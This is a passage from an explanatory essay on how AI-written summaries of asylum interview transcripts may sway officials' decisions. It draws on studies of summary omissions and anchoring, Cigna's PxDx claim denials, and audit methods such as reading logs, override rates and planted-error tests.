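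But the two doctors often disagreed. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71. About half of the omissions that mattered to at least one doctor mattered to only one, which makes any single omission rate uncertain. Asylum officials might disagree just as much. One might find the claimant's explanation of the two dates decisive, while another might consider it a detail that any summary could leave out.

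*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is still the main problem with AI chart review tools and is harder to detect than invented facts. It advises doctors to treat a summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for the chart.

Even a reader who has the source beside the summary may miss much of what the summary leaves out. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), three doctors compared AI summaries with their sources, marked important sentences that were missing and edited the summaries. By an automated count, their editing lowered the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, with or without help from CARE, a program that flags likely problems. The result is preliminary, because the doctors were co-authors of the study and no clinician scored the edited summaries. But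 the doctors were looking for omissions, and an official with a backlog may not look for them and so may miss more.

Summaries written by people can also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI and clinician summaries of the same simulated records. They rated the AI summary higher in 25 of 70 cases and found about as many inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries as in the AI ones. One clinician's summary had a significant omission. An office that replaced its summarizer with a colleague's notes would still have to worry about omissions.

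### What summaries overstate

A summary can also make a claim sound broader or more certain than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The ten models tested included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The summaries sometimes left out details that limited a conclusion, so a result from one group of patients might read like a result about patients in general.

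In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of probabilities is smaller than this ratio of odds. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, for example, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of AI summaries. That would still be a large difference, but less than three times the human rate.

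Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models overgeneralized about twice as often when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary, so an office can't assume that a stricter instruction will solve the problem.

All ten models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. But at least one of them, ChatGPT-4o, belongs to the same family as the asylum summarizer's model, which Computing describes as "GPT-4-based". Similar changes could harm an asylum claimant, although an interview transcript differs from a scientific paper. If she said, "I think it was March, but I was ill then," and the summary reads "She stated that the arrest took place in March", the summary contradicts the May date much more sharply than her own words do.

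### How wording changes the reading of the same material

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) tested whether the tone of a summary affects how people judge the material it describes. Participants received feedback from peers, and some also received an AI summary that put the feedback more positively. Those who had the summary rated the feedback and the reviewers as fairer, but they did not find the feedback more useful or the reviewers more expert.

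People with relevant knowledge are also sensitive to wording. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate research paper abstracts. Each abstract had three versions: the original, a rewrite of it by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the model's rewrites best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those it wrote from the full paper worst.

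The trust rating included whether readers trusted the research itself, which was the same in all three versions. The rewriting may have changed some content as well as the style, and nobody had to decide anything about the papers. But the result suggests that people's confidence in a piece of work depends partly on the quality of its summary.

### Tone and order in the *First Impressions* experiment

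Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied the tone of a summary and when people read it. They recruited 278 American adults online and asked each to judge four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) as if buying for a friend.

Participants rated each product three times, first after reading the seller's description, then after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and finally after reading the other. Each time, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales, so the researchers could see how much each source changed the ratings. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant saw the summary or the reviews first, and kept that order for all four products.

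The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries by hand to make positive and negative versions that covered the same features. For example, one version described the camera's autofocus as fast and the other described it as slow. They also chose favourable and unfavourable sets of reviews. Each participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, including two in which the summary contradicted the reviews.

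On average, the summary moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction, and their intention to buy it by 0.61 points. About half of the ratings did not change, so the others must have moved considerably more. The table shows how much the effect depended on tone and order. The figures are estimates from the study's statistical model for participants whose earlier rating was average.

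| Average shift toward the summary | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the product, negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Feeling about the product, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Intention to buy, negative summary | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Intention to buy, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A negative summary that came first had by far the largest effect. Some of the gap between the effects of negative and positive summaries may come from the rating scale. A seller's description probably leaves most people with a fairly good impression, so their ratings have more room to fall than to rise.

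The reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, the reviews moved feelings about 0.7 points further than the summary did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgments and that only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. They had predicted the effect of order, but the comparison showing that the reviews could displace an anchor was exploratory.

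This conclusion is more worrying for people who stop at the summary than for people who go on to read the reviews. The researchers measured how far ratings moved at each stage, which does not show that the final ratings depended on the reading order. If the summary had been a very strong anchor, the reviews should have moved ratings less when read after it, and they did not. A summary may also move ratings less when read second simply because someone who has just read the reviews learns little from it.

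An official who reads the whole transcript after a misleading summary may therefore recover from much of its effect, but one who reads only the summary has nothing to correct a negative first impression.

A larger experiment also found that summaries shift readers' views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 participants mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Participants who saw an AI summary then held attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance than those of a control group who saw no summary.

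### Why shoppers are weak evidence about officials

Participants in *First Impressions* earned $2.50 for about ten minutes' work, and choosing the wrong camera had no consequences for them. They did not have to give reasons or defend them on appeal. An asylum official has training, a legal standard to apply and a duty to consider everything material. He also decides similar cases every week, so he may notice when a summary looks odd.

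The product reviews also differed from an asylum transcript. Reviews are opinions, and four are a small sample, so a shopper can sensibly give some weight to a summary of many others. The transcript is the whole interview, so a summary of it adds no evidence. The researchers also made their summaries more one-sided than real ones usually are. One that condemns nearly every feature of a camera is much harsher than an asylum summary that lists two dates under "inconsistencies".

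But some differences suggest officials could be more vulnerable. A shopper can read four reviews in a couple of minutes and see at once that the summary is wrong. The official has to keep 60 pages in mind, and the passage that contradicts the summary may be two lines long. He may also be tired, and unlike the shoppers, he can save an hour by reading carelessly.

The experiment therefore shows that order can have an effect when people read a summary and its source together. It provides little evidence about how large the effect would be in an asylum office.

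### Experiments with law students, doctors and court users

A legal experiment found no such effect. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 American law students three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Some students also got a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some got AI highlighting, and others got both or neither. The students answered factual questions about each complaint and rated whether the plaintiff should win.

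The summaries could easily have favoured the plaintiffs, because they presented allegations as facts. One began, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". Yet students who had the summaries rated the plaintiffs' cases no differently from students who did not. They also answered as accurately and were as likely to read to the end.

The null result has limits. A one-sentence summary can't replace a whole complaint, and the students needed the complaint to answer detailed questions about it. Two lawyers had approved every summary as ready to publish, so the experiment did not test bad ones. With only about 50 students in each of the four groups, it could have missed a small effect. The data also date from 2022, before tools like the asylum summarizer existed.

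The summaries did not save the students any time either. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to under 16, without changing their accuracy or ratings. This gives some support to the barristers' proposal that an asylum tool should only index the transcript, since highlighting, like an index, points to passages without removing any text.

Doctors in a randomized trial also showed no sign of simply adopting a machine's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether software could distinguish the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The software did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

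This makes wholesale copying unlikely in that setting, and the trial is valuable because the patients were real. But the chatbot could still have changed some diagnoses. The two sets of notes could have looked alike even if it had made some doctors more cautious and others less, or had changed one case in 50. The risk scores reviewed in *Man and machine* have also had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

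Other research found that AI changed what people did for the better. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with court attorneys and judges on a tool for cases in which the defendant never responds. A court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The tool recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes supporting passages from the filings. On requirements that required a lot of searching through documents, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, compared with people working alone.

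These are the largest gains, and the tool makes recommendations, which go further than a summary. But users who ignored the tool to protect their independence would have made more mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because readers can check them quickly.

The timing of help also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions considerably improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly improved it if they came afterwards. Making officials judge before they see a summary protects them from a bad summary, but it may also stop them from benefiting from a good one.

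Short experiments may also miss habits that develop with use. Officials may use a summarizer every working day, while the law students read three summaries. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own social psychology research, in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers. When such a tool later made mistakes, they were less able to spot even obvious ones. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it supports running longer experiments but doesn't show how large the problem is.

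### Weight on advice

Researchers who study advice often measure how far a person moves toward it. Their usual measure, weight on advice, is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous. Software then suggests 70%, and she revises her estimate to 61%. She has moved 21 of the 30 points between her first estimate and the software's, so her weight on advice is 21/30, or 0.7. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

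*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, found that people ended up, on average, about halfway (0.51) between their own assessment and the system's. They moved toward the advice whether it would improve their assessment or make it worse, and they seemed to do so more under time pressure.

The formula requires a first judgment made before seeing the advice. If the pathologist had seen the 70% before making an estimate, her answer of 61% could have been her own view all along. The formula also fails when her first estimate matches the advice, because it then divides by zero, so the pathology researchers had to exclude those cases. Such agreement doesn't show what she would have done if the advice had been different.

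The measure also needs a numerical scale. An official who can only grant or refuse will score 0 or 1 whenever he disagrees with a recommendation, so the score would not show that a summary had weakened his confidence without changing his decision. He could rate the claimant's credibility from 0 to 100 instead, but the summary contains no number to put in the formula. An office would have to invent one, for example by asking other officials what rating they would give from the summary alone. *First Impressions* avoided this problem by measuring only how many points people's ratings moved, which doesn't show what fraction of the way they moved toward the rating the summary implied.

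A high value is not in itself an error. If the right answer in the example is 70%, the pathologist should have moved further. More generally, the best weight depends on how accurate each source is. If neither source leans in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (machine's typical error)²].

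If the pathologist and the machine are both typically wrong by 10 points, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 100/200, or 0.5. If the machine is typically wrong by only 5 points, the best weight rises to 100/125, or 0.8, and the pathologist's 0.7 is slightly too low. If the machine is typically wrong by 20 points, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2, and her 0.7 is far too high.

The average of 0.51 could therefore be close to ideal for people and software of equal accuracy. It is more troubling that people also moved toward the advice when it made their assessments worse. A good judge of advice would follow it more closely when it is right, so an office would learn more from comparing the weight people give to good and bad advice than from one overall average.

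The formula for the best weight also applies poorly to summaries, because it treats the advice as separate evidence, and a summary comes from the transcript the official has already read. If he remembered and understood all 60 pages, the summary should not change his judgment. In practice, it should do so only when it brings up something he missed, forgot or misread.

### What people report about their own independence

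After each product, the participants in *First Impressions* ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved their rating further. The reverse was true in only about 5% of cases. Participants seem to have underestimated the summary's influence much more often than they overestimated it.

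This evidence isn't conclusive, because the analysis was exploratory and the question was about helpfulness, not influence. A summary might change a shopper's judgment a lot, and the shopper could still reasonably find the reviews more useful. People had some insight into what influenced them, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had changed their judgment more. Their ranking of the two sources matched the sources' influence in about two-thirds of cases. But the reviews were usually the stronger influence, so someone who always ranked them first would probably have been right about as often.

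Distrust of AI did not fully protect people either. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI," and most ranked the reviews first, but the summaries still shifted their judgments on average. A warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to help officials who already believe it. Wang and colleagues suggest showing people afterwards which source actually influenced them.

Akpinar and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and knowledge. Their readers were very confident in their guesses about whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, but they couldn't reliably tell. An asylum official knows which page the machine wrote, so he doesn't face that problem, but the study suggests that people can be sure about a machine's role and still be wrong.

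These results make it less reassuring that officials in the asylum pilots felt the summary had not influenced them. According to the Home Office, they also felt that it could not have, because it did not replace any stage of the process. That reason is about the procedure, and an official could give it without noticing anything about his own thinking. Users also said that the summary orientated them to the basis of the claim, which is how framing would begin.

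The officials may have been right that the summary did not influence them, but someone influenced without noticing would have said the same. An official who admits that a summary changed his mind is more informative, especially if he can point to the sentence that did it, because he has little reason to make that up.

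## What records of a decision can show

People are bad at reporting what influenced them, so an auditor checking whether an official relied on a summary needs evidence that doesn't depend on the official's memory. Software can log how long he spent on a case, which documents he opened and how often he departed from the machine's output. He also gives his reasons in the decision letter. None of this directly shows what he would have decided without the summary, and most of it is more useful for proving that he didn't read the record than that he did.

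### Time spent

A 60-page transcript with 300 words on each page contains 18,000 words, which take 75 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. Suppose the log shows that our official had the case open for nine minutes before refusing it. At an ordinary speed, he would have reached about page 7. He would have had to read 2,000 words a minute to finish the transcript, and even someone who reads three times as fast as most people would need 25 minutes. The log therefore rules out a full reading in that session.

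A log showing that the transcript was open for 75 minutes does not prove that the decision-maker read it, because he may have left it open during lunch. Software can stop the clock when nobody scrolls or types, but he can also scroll without taking anything in.

Intermediate times are hard to interpret. Officials who used the summarizer in the Home Office pilots averaged 49 minutes, which is long enough to read all of a 50-page transcript at a brisk 306 words a minute, or 39 pages of it at an ordinary pace.

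A short logged time can also make a conscientious official look careless, because he may have conducted the interview himself, read the transcript the week before or printed it. The log should therefore add up all his sessions and separate time spent on the transcript from time spent on the summary and the letter.

### The Cigna reviews

American health insurance provides an extreme example of short reviewing times. The news organization ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words at 240 words a minute.

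Cigna's software, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags mismatches. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Although PxDx is not a language model and doesn't write summaries, a doctor who sees only the codes can't notice what is missing, just as an asylum official who sees only a one-page summary can't.

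A few claims could have received careful reviews despite the average, but if the figure is right, at most one in 50 could have received a full minute.

Cigna called the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, but gave no other number. The number of denials supports a similar conclusion without any timing data. ProPublica reported that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. If she worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these counts.

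Cigna's main defence is that the claims needed little review. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after treatment, and that the resulting denials make up less than 1% of its claims. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that 94% of PxDx claims are paid automatically and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match.

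This defence is partly convincing, since checking two codes takes far less time than reading a transcript, and a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. But the 94% figure does not help Cigna much, because the complaint concerns the claims that doctors denied, and automatic approvals do not show how carefully the doctors considered those.

In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents and that two accreditation bodies had opened investigations. Patients sued in California that July. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system.

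The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that this plan wording does not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

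The case has not reached trial. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

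### Documents opened

If an official can see the transcript only through the case system, and the log of opened files shows that he never opened it, then he did not read it. A log of individual pages is more useful because it can show that page 41 never appeared on his screen. It can also show whether he opened the summary first.

The log cannot show that he understood page 41, or even that he looked at it. It may also count too many pages or too few. Some software loads a whole document at once and would record all 60 pages as opened, while an official who read a printed copy would seem to have opened none.

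Opening only a few pages of a transcript isn't always a sign of neglect. An official who searches it for "arrest" may open only pages 12, 30 and 41 and find what the summary left out. But he would miss evidence he didn't think to search for, which he also has a duty to consider.

An access log is also of little use unless a rule specifies what the decider must open. In the scheduling report, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". They did not mention the patient's medical records. A log proving that the doctors never opened those records might therefore not narrow the dispute, since the two sides would still disagree about whether the doctors had to open them.

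### Override rate

Suppose a tool recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases, and the official overrides it in 20. Whether this 2% override rate is good or bad depends on how often the tool was wrong.

| Errors the tool made | Most he could have caught | Fewest he could have missed | Fewest overrides that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 |

If the tool made 20 errors, he may have caught all of them with his 20 overrides, but if it made 200, he caught at most a tenth. He could also have caught none in either case, if he overrode the tool only when it was right. The override rate therefore means little without an independent estimate of the tool's errors.

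That estimate needs a reasonably large sample. If specialists check 100 random cases and find two errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. That would mean about 2 to 70 errors in 1,000 cases, so the official's 20 overrides might have caught all of them or fewer than a third.

Counting successful appeals instead would cost the department nothing extra, but few people appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The chair of the congressional committee pointed out that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, but those appeals concerned advance permission for treatment, not PxDx. Even if PxDx appeals succeeded as often, they would identify only 4% of all PxDx denials as mistakes, and they would not show how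 many of the 95% that went unappealed were also wrong.

A department can compare how often officials override the same tool. If it assigns cases at random and one official overrides the tool in 10 of 1,000 cases while another does so in 100 of 1,000, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. At least one of them is missing errors or seeing errors that aren't there, though the rates don't show which. The comparison would stop working if managers set a target rate, because officials could meet it by overriding the tool at random.

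When a summary makes no recommendation, the official has nothing to override. The closest equivalent is the number of faulty summaries that officials report, and interpreting it requires the same independent estimate of how many summaries are faulty. The Home Office's seven reports in four months would have looked reassuring without the specialists' separate checks.

### Written reasons

An auditor can learn more from the decision letter by comparing it with both the summary and the transcript. Suppose the letter mentions that the claimant's aunt collected her from the police station. If that fact is on page 23 of the transcript but not in the summary, the official almost certainly took it from the transcript, though he may have read only that page.

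An error that appears in both the summary and the decision letter is strong evidence that the official relied on the summary. If the claimant said she spent two nights in custody, and both documents say two weeks, the official probably took that fact from the summary without checking it. This evidence is available only when the summary contains an error, and it doesn't prove that the error affected the outcome. If the interpreter's wording was unclear, the official and the machine may even have misread it independently.

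The official may also address questions in the letter that the summary doesn't cover, such as whether the claimant could live safely in another part of her country. That suggests he thought about the claim for himself, provided he applied the point to her circumstances and didn't paste in a standard paragraph.

The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence, because a good summary contains most of the important facts, and an official who read every page might still write a letter that mentions only facts found in the summary. For a baseline, a department could run the summarizer on claims that officials decided before they had it and count the facts in those letters that the summaries omit. If the old letters contain six such facts on average and recent ones contain two, officials are probably using less of the transcript than they used to, unless the mix of claims or the style of the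 letters has changed.

Written reasons can also expose a bad decision that would look fine in a log. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna used PxDx to refuse payment for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no "previously documented" deficiency. An access log might well have shown that this doctor consulted the records, but only his written reason revealed that he was asking the patient to prove the deficiency before taking the test for it. An independent reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

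The comparison is much weaker when AI drafts the reasons. If the drafting tool has the transcript, it can mention the aunt from page 23 and discuss whether the claimant could move elsewhere, even if the official has read nothing. If it has only the summary, it may copy "two weeks" into the letter, and an official who read the transcript closely may miss this when proofreading. In both cases the auditor learns what material the tool used, not what the official considered. Leftover chatbot text or a hidden marker may reveal that a machine wrote the letter, but it doesn't show what the official considered either.

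The department can preserve some of the evidence by having the official write a few lines of reasons, with page numbers, before he requests a draft. It should also keep both the draft and the signed letter. If the draft omitted the second arrest and he added it, comparing the two would show that he knew about it.

### What the ICO and Oregon ask organizations to keep

In *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit for organizations that use AI, the ICO asks them to log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why. It also asks them to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which appears to cover cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. This is more useful than a log of overrides alone, which would be empty for an official who rubber-stamps everything.

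The ICO also expects a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. An organization that follows such a plan would have the independent estimate it needs to interpret its override rate. Reviewers should have manageable caseloads and enough time, and the organization should be able to arrange another review of cases if one reviewer proves unreliable. Testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information is optional.

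However, the page doesn't call for organizations to record which documents a reviewer opened or how long he spent on them. An official could enter "considered the dates, found them inconsistent" in the log without opening the transcript, and the entry would look complete.

Oregon's state government asks for less in its *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026). It treats a human review as sufficient when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for its use and something they will stand behind. Agencies must set out what a reviewer has to check, who may do it and who gives final approval. They need to log individual reviews only "if deemed appropriate", and to have a process for auditing that log only if the use requires it. For many uses, signing a document or closing a ticket is enough.

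This is reasonable for a routine internal memo, and Oregon doesn't want agencies to build a separate filing system for every use of AI. In the state's low-risk example, the reviewer scans the output and verifies critical facts such as names, dates and amounts. Uses flagged as higher-risk require a more detailed risk analysis and specific safeguards, so a decision about someone's benefits should get a closer review than the memo.

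But the low-risk check would not protect our claimant, because both dates in her summary are correct and a reviewer could verify them without reaching page 41. The reviewer should also be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This establishes who will take the blame, but an official can sincerely say it without knowing what the summary left out. A signature is also the only record that Cigna's doctors left on every denial.

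### A minimum log for the transcript

For the asylum transcript, a useful log could be quite short. The examples in the table describe an official who read everything.

| What to keep | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Final transcript, 60 pages; he did not conduct the interview | What he had to read and whether he already knew it |
| Reading | All pages shown between 9:10 and 10:29, with four minutes idle | Whether he had time to read it and whether page 41 appeared |
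| The summary | Exact text and software version, opened at 10:31 | What it omitted and when he saw it |
| Decision and reasons | "Grant. The police arrested her twice (page 41)" | Which evidence he used |
| Faults found | "Omits second arrest", or "none" | Whether he noticed errors that specialists later find |
| The letter | Any AI draft and the signed version | Who wrote the reasons and what he changed |

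The software can record most of this automatically, so the official need only write his brief reasons and any faults he found. Each entry is fairly easy to fake on its own. For example, he could leave the transcript open for 75 minutes without reading it, but it would be harder to also cite several relevant facts, from different parts of the transcript, that are missing from the summary. An office that lets officials read the summary first needs the log more, because it has no locked first judgment to compare with the final one. Even a complete log wouldn't show whether the summary made an official more sceptical when he reached page 41.

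The claimant also needs a way to obtain the log. Three of the six original plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna had no PxDx denial letters on file for them. A company medical officer stated that Cigna sends such a letter whenever it uses PxDx to deny a claim. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict the company's records. The officer may well have been right, but a claimant who suspects that an official never opened her transcript would be in a similarly weak position if only the department could see the log.

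### The cost of being monitored

A log intended to show that officials read carefully can also be used to make them work faster. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who knows that her employer tracks her speed may feel pressure to hurry, even if, as the company says, she has no incentive to deny claims. If an asylum office ranked its staff by minutes per transcript, it would discourage them from reading carefully.

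Monitoring can distort behaviour in other ways. Fast readers might leave files open to avoid suspicion, and slow readers might skip pages to avoid looking inefficient. Officials will also be less willing to admit that they missed something if their manager can use the entry against them. A ministry that could see which pages a judge had opened might gain influence over the judge, who is supposed to be independent of it.

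An office could reduce these drawbacks by opening individual logs only when a claimant appeals or an auditor selects the case at random, and by not using them to rank staff. It should also let officials see and correct their own entries, since a log doesn't record when someone reads a printed copy.

Comparing an official's caseload with the time needed to read the transcripts is a useful check that doesn't require monitoring anyone. An official with 15 claims to decide in a week needs almost 19 hours to read 15 transcripts of this length, which is about half his working time. With 30 claims, reading alone would take 37.5 hours and leave him almost no time to interview claimants or write decisions. A department that sets such a caseload can't reasonably expect its officials to read every page, even if its instructions require it.

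## What planted errors, altered summaries and repeat decisions can show

Records can't show what an official would have decided with a different summary or none, but an office can get closer to an answer by changing what officials see and comparing their decisions.

An agency can test whether a summary affects decisions by giving different versions of a file to different officials, chosen at random. One official can't judge the same claim from both versions, because he can't forget the first summary before he decides again. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally strict, experienced and tired, so a clear difference between their decisions probably comes from the version they read. Logs don't offer this comparison, because officials who open the transcript may grant more claims due to what they read or because they were already more sympathetic.

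### Planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into a summary to see whether the decider finds it. In an asylum office, a specialist would read a transcript, write a correct summary, and then change one fact that could affect the outcome. A colleague would confirm that the rest is accurate. Officials would receive a mix of altered and unaltered summaries, each with its transcript, and decide the claims as usual. The office would record the errors they report and what they decide.

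The office has to plant errors because nobody knows how many real ones officials miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had the same problem with an AI program that looks for mistakes in published papers. People could check whether the program's warnings were correct, but not what share of all the mistakes it had caught. To measure that share, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the program found.

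In an invented example, an office plants 60 errors and officials find 21 of them, a detection rate of 35%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 24% to 48%. Even at the top of that range, officials would miss more than half of such errors.

| Planted error (invented figures) | Planted | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, such as "two weeks in custody" for two nights | 30 | 17 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
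| Omission, such as the explanation on page 41 | 30 | 4 | 13% | 5% to 30% |
| Both kinds | 60 | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% |

The office should report the two kinds separately, because a test that used only false statements would make these officials look much more careful than they are. Omissions also seem to be harder for AI systems to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information. People may do better than these systems.

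The intervals in the table assume that each error went to a different official. If six officials each received ten, the results would be less informative, because a careful official will find most of her ten and a careless one will miss most of his. The equivalent number of independent results is approximately

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of planted errors, m is the number each official received, and ρ measures how similar one official's results are to each other, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.2, the 60 errors are worth only about 21, and the interval for a 35% detection rate widens to about 19% to 56%.

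The office should count an error as found only if the official identifies it. Otherwise, an official who calls every summary unreliable would get credit for finding every error. Deciding whether an official has identified an error requires judgment when officials describe faults in their own words. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers the same paper with planted errors and needed written criteria for matching their comments to those errors. The untouched summaries show how often officials report faults that don't exist. Litvak did not measure such false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

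An official should also have to consult the transcript to find the error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put errors into AI-written plans to test whether people relied too much on the plans, and avoided errors that would make a plan contradict the draft that accompanied it. If an asylum summary says that the police arrested the claimant in June and that she left the country in May, an official can spot the mistake without opening the transcript.

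An official may miss an error in the summary, or not bother to report it, and still decide correctly from the transcript, so the office also needs to look at his decision and reasons. If he grants the claim because of the two arrests on page 41, the summary's omission of them did no harm.

Planted errors test whether officials check facts, but not whether a correct summary influences how they interpret those facts. An official could correct "two weeks" to "two nights" and still accept the summary's portrayal of the claimant as evasive.

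### False guns in airport baggage

Airport security has used a similar test, called threat image projection, for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was introducing the method at airport checkpoints. The fictional threats would appear at random throughout a screener's shift, and officials hoped that this would make screeners more diligent. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

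Britain regulates threat image projection for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The company lists benefits that include better vigilance and more practice at recognizing threats, but it is not a neutral source because it has supported the British scheme for more than 20 years.

An FAA test plan by Maguire and Dunn covered a task closer to the asylum official's. In that task, a scanner automatically flags checked bags that may contain explosives, and the screener decides which of those bags are dangerous and which are false alarms. The plan was to test whether planted images improved screeners' detection of homemade bombs and kept it high. An asylum office should likewise check whether its test works before relying on the results.

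Airport research also suggests caution about judging individuals. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results for each screener, using a large set of threats that represents what screeners need to find, and considering how difficult each image is, including the angle of the object and the clutter around it. In a transcript, difficulty might depend on the length of the relevant passage and whether the claimant says the same thing elsewhere.

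An official who finds three of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. One who finds all ten could have a true rate as low as about 70%. If an office disciplined the first official and promoted the second on this evidence, it might be responding to luck rather than skill.

Screeners' attention may also decline over a shift. To prevent this, the EU limits them to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Asylum officials may read transcripts for hours, so an office should plant errors in files they read at different times of day.

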